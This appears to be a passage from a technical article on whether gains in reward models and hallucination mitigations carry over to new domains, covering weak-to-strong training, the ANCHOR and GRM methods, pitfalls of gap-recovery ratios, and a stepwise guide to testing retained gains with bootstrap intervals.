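On creative writing, RM-OPD was 5 points ahead in the best-of-n test but almost 3 points behind on pairs. The best-of-n test uses fixed lists of answers, and a model gets credit only if it prefers the right answer to every other one on the list. This favours a model whose mistakes are concentrated in a few lists. Suppose each list requires three comparisons and a model gets 65% of comparisons right. It gets 27% of the lists right if its mistakes are independent, but 65% if they all fall in the same lists. This could explain why RM-OPD was worse on pairs but better on lists, although the two tests may also differ in difficulty.

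Su and colleagues compare ways of training models that write critiques, but they don't compare these models with explicit or implicit reward models trained on the same data. Their results therefore can't show whether writing a critique helps a reward model transfer to new domains.

### What this means for models tuned with DPO

A DPO-tuned model can have poor ranking accuracy on paraphrases and still write good answers. It must give sensible rewards to any wording to rank well, but it needs only one good wording to answer well. For example, a model that has learned to favour "yes" but not "certainly" can still answer correctly.

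SENTINEL's results fit this view, since rewriting its training sentences barely changed how often the tuned model hallucinated on Object HalBench.

The weakness matters more when developers use the implicit reward to label new data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* tested this by tuning Gemma 2B with DPO and then having it write eight answers to each new prompt. Either an explicit reward model or the implicit one picked the best and worst answers as a new preference pair for further tuning. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. If the two win rates were independent, the gap would be a little under two standard errors, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

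Implicit rewards can also mislead developers who use them to monitor training. In the DA-DPO experiments, for example, the rising rewards on held-out pairs may partly reflect familiar wording. All the comparisons in this section used text alone, so the size of this effect in vision-language models is unknown.

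## Reward-model improvements that fail on another preference dataset

A training method can improve a reward model on the dataset it was trained on without improving it on others. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Khoi Le, Tri Cao and colleagues looked for such failures by comparing training methods on several preference datasets. Most improvements carried over to some extent, but a method's gain on the training dataset poorly predicted its gain on the others. The team suspects that gains fail to transfer because training moves the model's internal representations too far from their starting point, but the evidence for this is mixed.

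### Learning from a weaker model's labels

The experiments use weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model (the student) learns from labels produced by a weaker one (the teacher). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

The student can outperform its teacher because what it has already learned may make the right answer easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves for a regression setting that the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the student's error on the teacher's labels, and a student that copied its teacher exactly would not improve on it.

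Burns and colleagues found that student models trained on a weaker teacher's labels typically closed about half the performance gap between the teacher and students trained on correct labels in language tasks, but only about 10% of it in reward modelling. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often began to overfit to the teacher's errors before finishing one pass over the data.

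### Six datasets and 24 transfers

Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness:

- **Helpfulness:** Anthropic Helpful has human choices between two answers, HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback has GPT-4 ratings.
- **Harmlessness:** Anthropic Harmless has human choices, PKU-SafeRLHF compares safer answers with less safe ones, and RAIL applies several "responsible AI" criteria.

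They split each source training set in half. The teacher learned from the original labels in one half, then estimated the probability that each answer in the other half was the better one. The student learned only from those probabilities. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on original labels and called it the ceiling.

The teacher–student pairs were Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B. The team tested each student on its source dataset and on the other two in the same category, which makes 24 transfers. They used no target data to train the teacher, label pairs or tune the student, and averaged accuracies over three random seeds.

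Datasets in the same category still differ greatly. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 but 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Prompts, answer sources and labelling rules also differ, and the team didn't vary these factors separately.

### Three measures of a gain

Let $A_w$ be the teacher's accuracy and $A_m$ the student's, with $S$ for the source dataset and $T$ for the target. The paper's three measures are

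$$\text{WRG} = A_m(S) - A_w(S), \qquad \text{AOG} = A_m(T) - A_w(T),$$

$$\text{NTS} = \text{AOG} - \max\big(0,\; A_w(S) - A_m(S)\big).$$

Weak-to-Strong Raw Gain (WRG) is the student's lead over its teacher on the source dataset. Absolute OOD Gain (AOG, where OOD means out-of-distribution) is its lead on the target dataset. Net Transfer Score (NTS) subtracts any accuracy the student lost on the source relative to its teacher.

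The table shows the accuracies of the Llama models with HelpSteer3 as the source. The naive student fits the teacher's probabilities. The confidence-based student adds a loss, from Burns and colleagues, that reinforces its own predictions when they conflict with the teacher's. In SEAM, the pretrained strong model writes reasons that the weak model uses when choosing labels. ANCHOR is the team's own method.

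| Model | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.03% | 52.96% | 63.89% |
| Naive student | 75.74% | 54.42% | 68.69% |
| Confidence-based student | 71.91% | 61.02% | 71.53% |
| SEAM student | 58.36% | 62.91% | 70.14% |
| ANCHOR student | 77.60% | 61.15% | 71.82% |
| Ceiling (original labels) | 79.34% | 60.98% | 73.50% |

For the confidence-based student on Anthropic Helpful, WRG is 71.91 − 74.03 = −2.12 and AOG is 61.02 − 52.96 = 8.06. Their sum, NTS, is 5.94. SEAM has a higher AOG, 9.95, but it loses 15.67 points on the source, so its NTS is −5.72.

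In NTS, a point lost on the source exactly cancels a point gained on the target. That suits a developer who needs the model on both datasets, but AOG is the better measure for one who will use it only on the target.

### Source gains were a poor guide to target gains

When Qwen was trained on Anthropic Harmless, the naive student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on the source dataset. Its lead shrank to 0.52 points on RAIL but grew to 2.05 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The RAIL test set has 973 pairs, so the lead there is about five pairs and could be chance.

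Ranking students by their gains on the source dataset can give the wrong order for their gains on target datasets. The naive Llama student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF gained 4.91 points on its source and 2.65 and 2.26 on its targets. The naive Qwen student trained on Anthropic Helpful gained only 0.45 points on its source but 5.57 and 5.15 on its targets.

Gains did not generally shrink on new datasets. Averaged over all settings, the naive students beat their teachers by 1.2 points on the source dataset and 2.4 on the target datasets. This is probably partly because the teacher learned from the source's original labels, which makes it hardest to beat there.

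A student can have a positive AOG and still be inaccurate, because the teacher may also do badly on the target. The naive Llama student in the table beats its teacher on Anthropic Helpful but orders only 54% of pairs correctly.

### How a ratio can reach 1,537%

Earlier weak-to-strong work usually reported performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues defined as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

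Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0% for a student that only matches its teacher and 100% for one that matches the ceiling. It works well when the ceiling is far above the teacher, but with Qwen and PKU-SafeRLHF, the teacher scored 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%. The confidence-based student scored 89.20%, so its PGR was 1.23/0.08, or 1,537.5%.

The PGR's denominator corresponds to about one of the 1,222 test pairs. If the ceiling had ordered two fewer pairs correctly, the denominator would have been about −0.08 and the PGR about −1,500%, even if the student had stayed the same. This student's lead also disappeared on Anthropic Harmless, where its NTS was −0.39. SEAM had an even higher PGR of 4,200% on PKU-SafeRLHF, but it trailed its teacher by 8.49 points on Anthropic Harmless.

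PGR can be high even when the student scores below its teacher. When Qwen was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the teacher scored 59.43%, the ceiling 58.40%, and the ANCHOR student 56.82%. The student was 2.61 points below the teacher and the ceiling was 1.03 points below, so PGR, the ratio of the two, was 253%.

EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with open models, excluded four datasets on which every model was nearly perfect. Some of its other values for performance gap recovered (PGR) were so low that it cut them off a graph. A small denominator can distort any ratio of gains in this way, including retained gain for a hallucination mitigation, so researchers also need to report the underlying differences.

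### ANCHOR: a penalty on changed hidden states

ANCHOR (Representation Anchoring) keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained strong model during training and penalizes the student when its hidden states move away from the copy's. For an answer with $T$ tokens and hidden states of length $d$, the penalty is

$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t(x,y) - h_t^{0}(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $h_t$ is the student's last-layer hidden state at token $t$ and $h_t^{0}$ is the frozen copy's. For answers $y^a$ and $y^b$, the total loss is

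$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{w2s}} + \lambda\big[D(x,y^a) + D(x,y^b)\big].$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss with the teacher's probabilities as labels. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.0001. If every coordinate moved by 3, $D$ would be 9 for each answer and the penalty would be 0.0018, while the preference loss is 0.69 for a student that gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. The frozen copy added about 14% to training time in a representative run, and the finished reward model runs without it.

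Le and colleagues report that ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, which cover 12 source gains, 24 target gains and 24 net transfer scores. Many of these comparisons overlap, because the net transfer score equals the target gain whenever the student doesn't fall below its teacher on the source. On target gains alone, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 13 of 24.

Those counts may be slightly too favourable. Seven of ANCHOR's 36 reported gains don't match the accuracies listed elsewhere in the paper, while all 36 of the naive student's do. Recalculating the counts from those accuracies gives 36 of 60 overall and 11 of 24 for target gains.

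The naive student is a better baseline than the teacher for judging the method itself, because it differs from the ANCHOR student only in how it was trained. By the listed accuracies, ANCHOR beat the naive student by an average of 1.1 points on source datasets and 0.9 on targets, so most of the improvement carried over to the target datasets. But the advantage on targets was 1.5 points for helpfulness and only 0.3 for harmlessness. Nearly half of the total advantage on targets came from the two Llama transfers from HelpSteer3, the setting in which the team chose $\lambda$ (using source data only). Without them, the average falls to about 0.6.

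The team also used the Llama reward models to pick the best of four UltraFeedback answers. After training on HelpSteer3, the ANCHOR model chose the top answer 48.9% of the time and the naive model 45.2%. When the models were trained on Anthropic Helpful, the difference was only about one percentage point.

### GRM: keeping the ability to write

An earlier method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), has a similar aim. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) start from a finding that a newly added, randomly initialized output layer can distort a network's pretrained features. GRM keeps the language model's original word-predicting layer beside the new scoring layer. Both read the same hidden states, and training combines two losses:

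$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

The simplest version of the text loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big)$, which decreases as the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability. The hidden states must therefore remain useful for generating text. ANCHOR instead ties them directly to their original values.

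The table shows Gemma 2B reward models trained on Unified-Feedback. The frozen model keeps its pretrained weights and trains only the scoring layers.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (source) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
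| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

With 400,000 training pairs, GRM beat the standard model by 1.1 points on the source dataset, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench, so an in-distribution test alone would have understated its value. With 40,000 pairs, however, a GRM scored about 3 points lower than the standard model on RewardBench's reasoning category.

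GRM was trained on the dataset's own preference labels, so its results suggest that protecting hidden states can help even without a weak teacher. But the text loss also gives the model extra training on what chosen answers look like, which may account for some of the gain.

### When the teacher labels unfamiliar data

A shift can also occur earlier, between the teacher's training data and the data it labels. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested this with images corrupted in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, the naive student did worse than its teacher.

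PGR fell less on preference data. When a teacher trained on helpfulness labelled harmlessness pairs, the naive student's PGR was 21.8%, compared with 23.3% when the teacher had also trained on harmlessness. The experiment with the shifted teacher used three times as many pairs to tune the student, which may have hidden some of the drop.

The team's remedy, RAVEN, trains several teachers and learns how to weight them while training the student. It starts with examples on which all the teachers agree. On three image datasets, Jeon and colleagues report a 55% improvement in average PGR over the best comparable method, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 49.7% to 51.5%. RAVEN addresses unreliable labels, whereas ANCHOR limits how far those labels can change the student.

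Some methods fail even when developers retrain them on the new data. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better weak-to-strong methods on chat preferences. The best method reached a PGR of 97%, compared with 23% for methods tuned by two researchers. It reached 94% on mathematics but only 47% on code. The second-best method reached 75% on mathematics and made results worse on code. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the second method's failure on code to its reliance on the student model's predictions before training, which were weaker on code.

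### Is drift in the representations the cause?

The experiments support the claim that restraining changes to a pretrained model often helps it transfer. But they don't establish that drift is the main reason for poor transfer, and Le and colleagues say it may not be the only one.

Their best evidence comes from Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. By two measures of similarity between networks, ANCHOR generally kept the hidden states closer to the pretrained model's. The team also froze several trained models and fitted a simple linear classifier to each one's hidden states, using the original HelpSteer3 labels. The classifier was more accurate with ANCHOR than with naive training, by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. But the team didn't report this test for the pretrained model itself, so the results don't show that ANCHOR preserved information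 the pretrained model already had.

Models with less drift were sometimes less accurate. The strongest anchoring penalty kept the hidden states closest to the original but gave lower accuracy than the weakest one did. GRM's frozen model, which had no drift, was the least accurate on every test in the table. These results fit the team's view that moderate drift is best, but they also mean the amount of drift alone doesn't predict transfer.

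With HelpSteer3, stopping early or training fewer weights raised Llama's accuracy on both targets but lowered Qwen's. ANCHOR raised Qwen's accuracy on UltraFeedback by 4.5 points over naive training but lowered it on Anthropic Helpful by 2.6, and changing the penalty strength or the layer did not fix this drop. SEAM, which changes the labels, scored 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful, 8 points above the teacher. This suggests that HelpSteer3's preferences, as passed on through the teacher, were a poor match for Anthropic Helpful.

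Weak labels also account for little of the accuracy lost on new datasets. The naive students scored 6.4 points below strong models trained on the target dataset's own labels, while strong models trained on the source dataset's original labels scored 5.2 points below that same baseline. Drift could have affected the source-trained strong models too, but the team didn't try ANCHOR on them.

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a Llama-based reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. In one version the chosen answer was harmful, while in the other both answers were sound and the chosen one was more polite. Training on either version reduced the average angle between the hidden states of sound and harmful answers from about 28 degrees to about 4. Across eight kinds of advice, the model trained on harmful choices preferred the harmful answer in 88% of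 test pairs, and the model trained on polite choices did so in 10%, compared with 0% before training. The smaller angle may have done some harm in both models, but the labels determined which preference spread to new subjects.

Shortcuts are another possible cause. Ye and colleagues' method penalizes correlations between the reward and features such as length and an agreeable tone. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies how such correlations can make weak-to-strong training fail. A simple preference for length is unlikely to explain the results, because the longer answer is usually chosen in all three helpfulness datasets and usually rejected in all three harmlessness datasets. Subtler shortcuts remain possible, and ANCHOR might work partly by making them harder to learn.

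## How to test whether a mitigation's gain survives a new domain

A mitigation's gain is its improvement over an otherwise identical model without it. To test whether the gain survives a new domain, a developer needs at least four scores: the untreated and treated models' scores on the source domain, and the same two models' scores on the target domain. Here are invented hallucination rates for a method meant to make image descriptions more accurate:

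| Domain | Untreated | Treated | Absolute gain | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 50% |
| Target | 40% | 34% | 6 points | 15% |

The retained gain is the target gain divided by the source gain:

$$R = \frac{G_T}{G_S} = \frac{40-34}{30-15} = 0.4.$$

The method keeps 40% of its benefit in the new domain. Comparing only the treated models would overstate the loss. Their rates differ by 19 points, but 10 of those points were there before treatment, so only 9 are lost gain.

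### Step 1: Name what changes

A new benchmark usually differs from the training data in several ways at once. A developer should list the differences and first build tests that change only one:

| Change | How to change it alone |
|---|---|
| Images | Give the same instructions for a new kind of image, and keep the labelling rules |
| Prompts | Ask new kinds of question about the original images |
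| Answering model | For a reward model, have a new model answer the original prompts |
| Annotators | Have new people label the original answers by the original rules |
| Preference criteria | Have the original annotators relabel the original answers by new rules |

The next tests combine changes, because two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. The four-way split of prompts and answering models is a small example of such a test.

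A benchmark's name is a poor guide to how it differs from the training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VR-Thinker*, trained a reward model that compares AI-generated videos and can request extra frames before it decides. Most of its training pairs came from VideoGen-Reward, and one of its tests was VideoGen-RewardBench. *VR-Thinker* treats the benchmark as out-of-distribution despite the similar name, because its videos come from a separate public collection and from different video generators. That is a good reason to call it a new domain with respect to the video generators. But the same research team released both datasets, and both rate videos on fit to the prompt, visual quality and motion. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how the reward model would perform on new preference criteria.

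RMGAP, which Zhou and Li released in May 2026, changes the criteria for judging answers. Each of its 1,097 tasks pairs one set of four answers with prompts that call for different styles. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop.

Because the answers stay the same when the prompt changes, a reward model can't succeed by preferring one style. If it ignores the prompt and always ranks the four answers in the same order, it gets exactly 50% of pairs right, since its ranking of any two answers is right under one prompt and wrong under the other.

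Zhou and Li also paraphrased each prompt twice to separate the effect of wording from the effect of preference. The most accurate dedicated reward model gave the same ranking for all three wordings 58% of the time. A much larger general-purpose model, prompted to rank the whole list, was about as accurate, but its ranking stayed the same only 16% of the time. RMGAP states every preference in the prompt, though, so it doesn't cover annotators who apply different standards without stating them. Its prompts and answers are also all machine-written.

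### Step 2: Hold out whole domains in turn

A random split puts examples from every domain in both training and test data. *Domain Generalization* (2021), a survey of methods for unfamiliar data, describes the usual alternative, leave-one-domain-out testing. A developer with preference data for photographs, charts, documents and medical scans would train on three of these domains, test on the fourth, and repeat until each had been the test domain.

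If each training run uses a single domain, the same idea gives a matrix like the one for VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. Testing in both directions matters because the reward model trained on POVID failed on RLHF-V, while the one trained on RLHF-V partly worked on POVID.

### Step 3: Choose the method and its settings without target data

Developers usually try several versions of a method. If they choose the one that scores best on the target domain, its score there is no longer a fair test. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and their target scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best-scoring version will look about 3.7 points better than it is.

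Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compare three ways to choose settings for image classifiers:

- **Source validation:** choose the setting that does best on unseen examples from the source domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation:** leave out each source domain in turn, choose the setting with the best average on the domains left out, then retrain on all the sources.
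- **Target validation:** choose the setting that does best on examples from the target. They call this an "oracle" and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark a method.

Source validation is easy to run, but it favours settings that suit the source domain. Leave-one-domain-out validation is closer to the real problem of performing well on a new domain, but it needs several source domains. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) uses a separate validation domain instead. For example, a developer could train on photographs, choose settings on charts, and test once on medical scans.

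Using the test domain to choose settings can make a method seem to work when it otherwise would not. According to the clinical paper, most of the reported gains on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours predict the label differently in each domain, disappeared when researchers stopped choosing settings this way.

The untreated model needs to be built and tuned as carefully as the mitigated one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training, with no special method for new domains, had a higher average accuracy than the best published results on all four standard datasets they compared. On Office-Home, for example, it scored 67.5%, against 65.5% for the best published result. This was partly because they used a larger network than most earlier work. A mitigation can therefore seem to help only because its developers gave it a better base model or more tuning than the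 baseline.

### Step 4: Look for overlap

A target domain isn't new if some of its examples were in the training data. Developers should check for:

- identical images and prompts;
- resized, cropped or recoloured copies of an image;
- paraphrased prompts, which they can find by comparing vectors from a text-embedding model;
- images from a shared parent collection, such as COCO.

Zhou and Li used exact matching and embeddings to remove duplicate prompts within RMGAP. The same methods can find duplicates between a training set and a test set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found a less obvious overlap in Rotated MNIST, where each domain shows handwritten digits at a different angle. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits for every domain. They considered this a leak of test data, so they gave each domain its own digits.

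Finding overlap between a benchmark and a reward model's training data doesn't show how much the overlap affects the model's score. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, OpenReward, that searches reference sources before judging long answers. It did relatively less well on the public benchmark RewardBench than on their other tests, so they compared RewardBench with the training data of several reward models. They report substantial overlap for JudgeLRM and RM-R1 and minimal overlap for OpenReward.

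Overlap may explain the result for JudgeLRM. OpenReward led it by 7.1 points on another outside benchmark, PandaLM, but by only 3.2 on RewardBench. Overlap doesn't explain the result for RM-R1, because OpenReward's lead over that model grew from 6.7 points to 9.3. The team could have measured the effect by removing the overlapping test cases and rescoring every model.

Wang and colleagues measured how much VR-Thinker's accuracy depended on overlap between its training and test data. One of their test sets, MJ-Bench-Video, was a random split of a dataset that also supplied about 4% of the training data. When they retrained the model without that data, its accuracy on MJ-Bench-Video fell from 75.6% to 75.1%, and its accuracy on the other two benchmarks changed by at most 0.1 points. So neither leaked examples nor familiarity with the dataset contributed much to its accuracy on MJ-Bench-Video.

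Removing duplicates also does not fix quirks in how a dataset's makers labeled it. For OpenReward's training data, a language model answered each question twice, once with a relevant document and once without, and the answer written with the document counted as better. In one of the paper's examples, an answer begins by saying that the provided information does not discuss the topic. A reward model could learn to reject answers containing that phrase without checking any facts. OpenReward's accuracy was 91.3% on test sets built this way and 78.5% on the two outside benchmarks, though differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Controls that withhold the evidence, such as the text-only reward models trained on image data, can reveal this kind of shortcut.

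### Step 5: Run the untreated model on every domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, show why the untreated scores matter. In one experiment, they tuned language models on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. The scores below are win rates against a human-written summary, with another language model as the judge, and the retained gains are calculated from them. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method.

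| Model | Reddit (source) | News (target) | Gap | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untreated | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 | – |
| Llama, DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 | 0.94 |
| Llama, GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 2.43 |
| OLMo, untreated | 41.8% | 39.1% | 2.6 | – |
| OLMo, DPO | 87.8% | 66.9% | 20.9 | 0.60 |

DPO improved Llama's source score by 44.9 points and its target score by 42.1, so nearly all of its gain survived in the new domain. Karouzos and colleagues describe the 31.8-point gap between the two scores after DPO as a sign of overfitting to the source, but the untreated model already had a gap of 29.0 points. OLMo had a smaller gap after DPO but lost much more of its gain, even though an earlier training stage had included news summaries.

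The gap is also a poor way to compare methods. The Llama models trained with GRPO and DPO did almost equally well on news, and GRPO's gap was far smaller because it did worse on Reddit posts. Yet the team concludes from the smaller gap that GRPO prevents over-specialization.

The result also depends on which model is used as the untreated baseline. Before DPO, the Llama model went through ordinary fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, which raised its scores to 59.6% on Reddit and 36.1% on news. Measured from this fine-tuned model, DPO's retained gain was 0.73 instead of 0.94. To isolate the effect of one training stage, the untreated model should go through every other stage. Even then, the ratio is approximate here, because each domain has its own human summaries and raising the win rate by one point may be harder in one domain than in the other.

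### Step 6: Score the answers independently

The reward model under test can't also measure the improvement, because selection and tuning exploit its mistakes. The scores should come from people, or from a judge that shares neither training data nor a base model with the reward model. The scorer should not know which answers come from the treated model.

An independent judge can still distort the retained gain if it works better in one domain. Suppose it detects a share $s$ of the answers with hallucinations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the sound ones. If the true hallucination rate is $h$, the measured rate is

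$$\hat h = f + (s-f)h,$$

so the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by $s-f$. Say that the true gain is 10 points in both domains. On photographs, the judge detects 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, which makes the measured gain 8.5 points. On medical scans, it detects 60% and wrongly flags 15%, which makes the measured gain 4.5. The retained gain appears to be 0.53 when it is really 1.

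People therefore need to label a sample of answers in each domain. The developer can then estimate $s$ and $f$ for each domain and correct the gains, provided the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on treated and untreated answers. Karouzos and colleagues checked their judge on 60 items in each of two domains, with three annotators per domain. The judge agreed with the annotators 62–80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 69–77%.

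A judge also needs criteria for a good answer in the target domain. In another experiment, the same team tuned Llama on answers from an engineering forum and tested it on cooking questions. Its win rate was 61.5% with the standard judge, but 57.6% with a judge instructed to penalize answers in the wrong style for the domain. In one reply about roasting a turkey, for example, the model treated the vegetables under the bird mainly as a way to manage fat and smoke.

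A useful check is to score two sets of answers from the untreated model as if one set came from a treated model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this null test. If the scoring finds a clear difference between the two sets, something is wrong with the scoring.

### Step 7: Check that the model isn't just saying less

The easiest way to avoid false statements is to make fewer statements. Let $M$ be the set of objects a description mentions and $A$ the set that annotators marked in the image. *Image Tokens Matter* (2025) gives formulas for two measures:

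$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|M\cap A|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|M\cap A|}{|A|}.$$

CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the image, and Cover is the share of objects in the image that the description mentions. Suppose an image contains ten marked objects. The untreated model mentions eight objects, six of which are in the image, so CHAIR is 25% and Cover is 60%. The treated model mentions four objects, all in the image, so CHAIR falls to 0%, but Cover also drops to 40%.

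Methods that reduce hallucination often reduce coverage too. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) tested six methods that change how a model generates answers, using three vision-language models. None gave both the lowest hallucination and the highest coverage. Preference-tuned models show the same pattern. Compagnoni and colleagues compared their object-detector method with REVERSE, using LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER. REVERSE had a hallucination rate of 10.2%, compared with 14.7% for the object-detector method. But REVERSE lowered coverage from 51.7% to 26.9%, while the object-detector method lowered it by only 5.1 points.

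Some researchers combine accuracy and coverage into one number. *PerturboLLaVA* (2025) proposes such a score because earlier measures tended to give higher scores to short, confident answers. The harmonic mean is a common choice, and in the ten-object example it falls from 0.67 to 0.57, so the treated model is worse overall. But a single number hides how the developer weighs the two. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), which introduced CHAIR, notes that many visually impaired people value correctness over coverage. It is clearer to report accuracy and coverage separately, as *VALOR-EVAL* (2024) does, and to decide before the test how much loss of coverage is acceptable.

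Limiting answer length only partly controls for brevity. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) presents a method that cut the average caption from 61.1 words to 29.6 and the share of real objects mentioned from 78% to 70%. To test whether brevity explained the reduction in hallucination, the paper also compares the treated and untreated models with both limited to 64 tokens. The share of captions with a hallucination still fell, from 28.0% to 21.5%. But the treated captions averaged 27.9 words and the untreated ones 49.5, so their lengths still weren't comparable.

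Counting objects also misses lost detail, such as an object's colour or exact type. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (2024) describes a test that can detect this loss. A language model tries to answer about 50 multiple-choice questions on an image, using only the caption. The more questions it gets right, the more information the caption contains.

General ability needs separate tests, on tasks unlike those the mitigation targets. Tests on blurred documents, for example, showed damage from plain DPO that did not show up on general benchmarks. Reading a sample of answers also helps. A summarizer that Karouzos and colleagues trained on machine-made preferences for news articles had a high win rate, but about 10% of its summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of human ones. The judge couldn't detect the repetition because it scored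 one summary at a time.

### Step 8: Put an interval on the lost gain

In the opening example, the gain was 9 points smaller on the target. That difference could be due to chance, depending on the number of images and how the treatment changed individual answers. Suppose each model writes one description per image. On the source, the treatment removes hallucinations from 20% of descriptions and adds them to 5%, for a net gain of 15 points. On the target, it removes them from 16% and adds them to 10%, for a net gain of 6 points.

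A developer can find an interval by resampling images, a method called the bootstrap:

1. For each image, record whether the untreated and treated descriptions contain a hallucination.
2. From the source images, draw a new sample of the same size at random, allowing repeats. Keep the two results for each image together.
3. Do the same for the target images.
4. Recalculate both gains, their difference and the retained gain.
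5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If both domains use the same images, for example when only the prompts change, the same draw should be used for both. The table gives the intervals to expect with 50 or 500 images per domain, based on a normal approximation.

| Quantity | Estimate | 50 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source gain (points) | 15 | 2 to 28 | 11 to 19 |
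| Target gain (points) | 6 | −8 to 20 | 2 to 10 |
| Difference between gains (points) | 9 | −10 to 28 | 3 to 15 |
| Retained gain | 0.4 | −0.7 to 4.3 | 0.1 to 0.8 |

With 50 images, the size of the main human evaluation for M-HalDetect, the results are compatible with a complete loss of the gain, no loss, or a larger gain on the target. With 500, the results clearly show that the method helps on the target but less than on the source, though the estimate of how much gain is retained is still imprecise.

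Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for choosing the sample size in advance. Adapted to the difference between two gains, it is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(V_S+V_T)}{\delta^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of images per domain, $\delta$ is the difference to detect, and $V_S$ and $V_T$ are the variances of the change per image. The $z$ terms set the error rates. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, their squared sum is 7.85. The variances in the example are 0.228 and 0.256, so detecting a 9-point difference takes about 470 images per domain.

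Keeping each image's results together removes some of the noise from the comparison, because both models tend to fail on the same difficult images. In the example, treating the two source scores as independent would make the interval on the source gain about 22% wider.

Several answers about one image aren't independent evidence. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the usual one. If a developer collects ten descriptions of each of 50 images, and the results for one image have a correlation of 0.3, those 500 descriptions provide only about as much information as 135 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles both pairing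 and grouped questions.

Resampling images doesn't show how much the gain might vary between training runs with different random seeds. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times, with new data splits, starting weights and candidate settings each time.

Testing many domains also raises the risk of a false positive. If a mitigation has no effect in any of ten domains, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one domain shows a statistically significant effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes corrections for comparing several models on the same questions.

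### Step 9: Read the pattern, not just the ratio

In the invented results below, the hallucination rate without the mitigation is 30% on the source domain and 40% on the target domain, except in the second row, where the target rate differs.

| Pattern | Source | Target | Retained gain | Relative reduction, source and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | 30% → 15% | 40% → 25% | 1.0 | 50%, 38% |
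| Little to remove | 30% → 15% | 4% → 2% | 0.13 | 50%, 50% |
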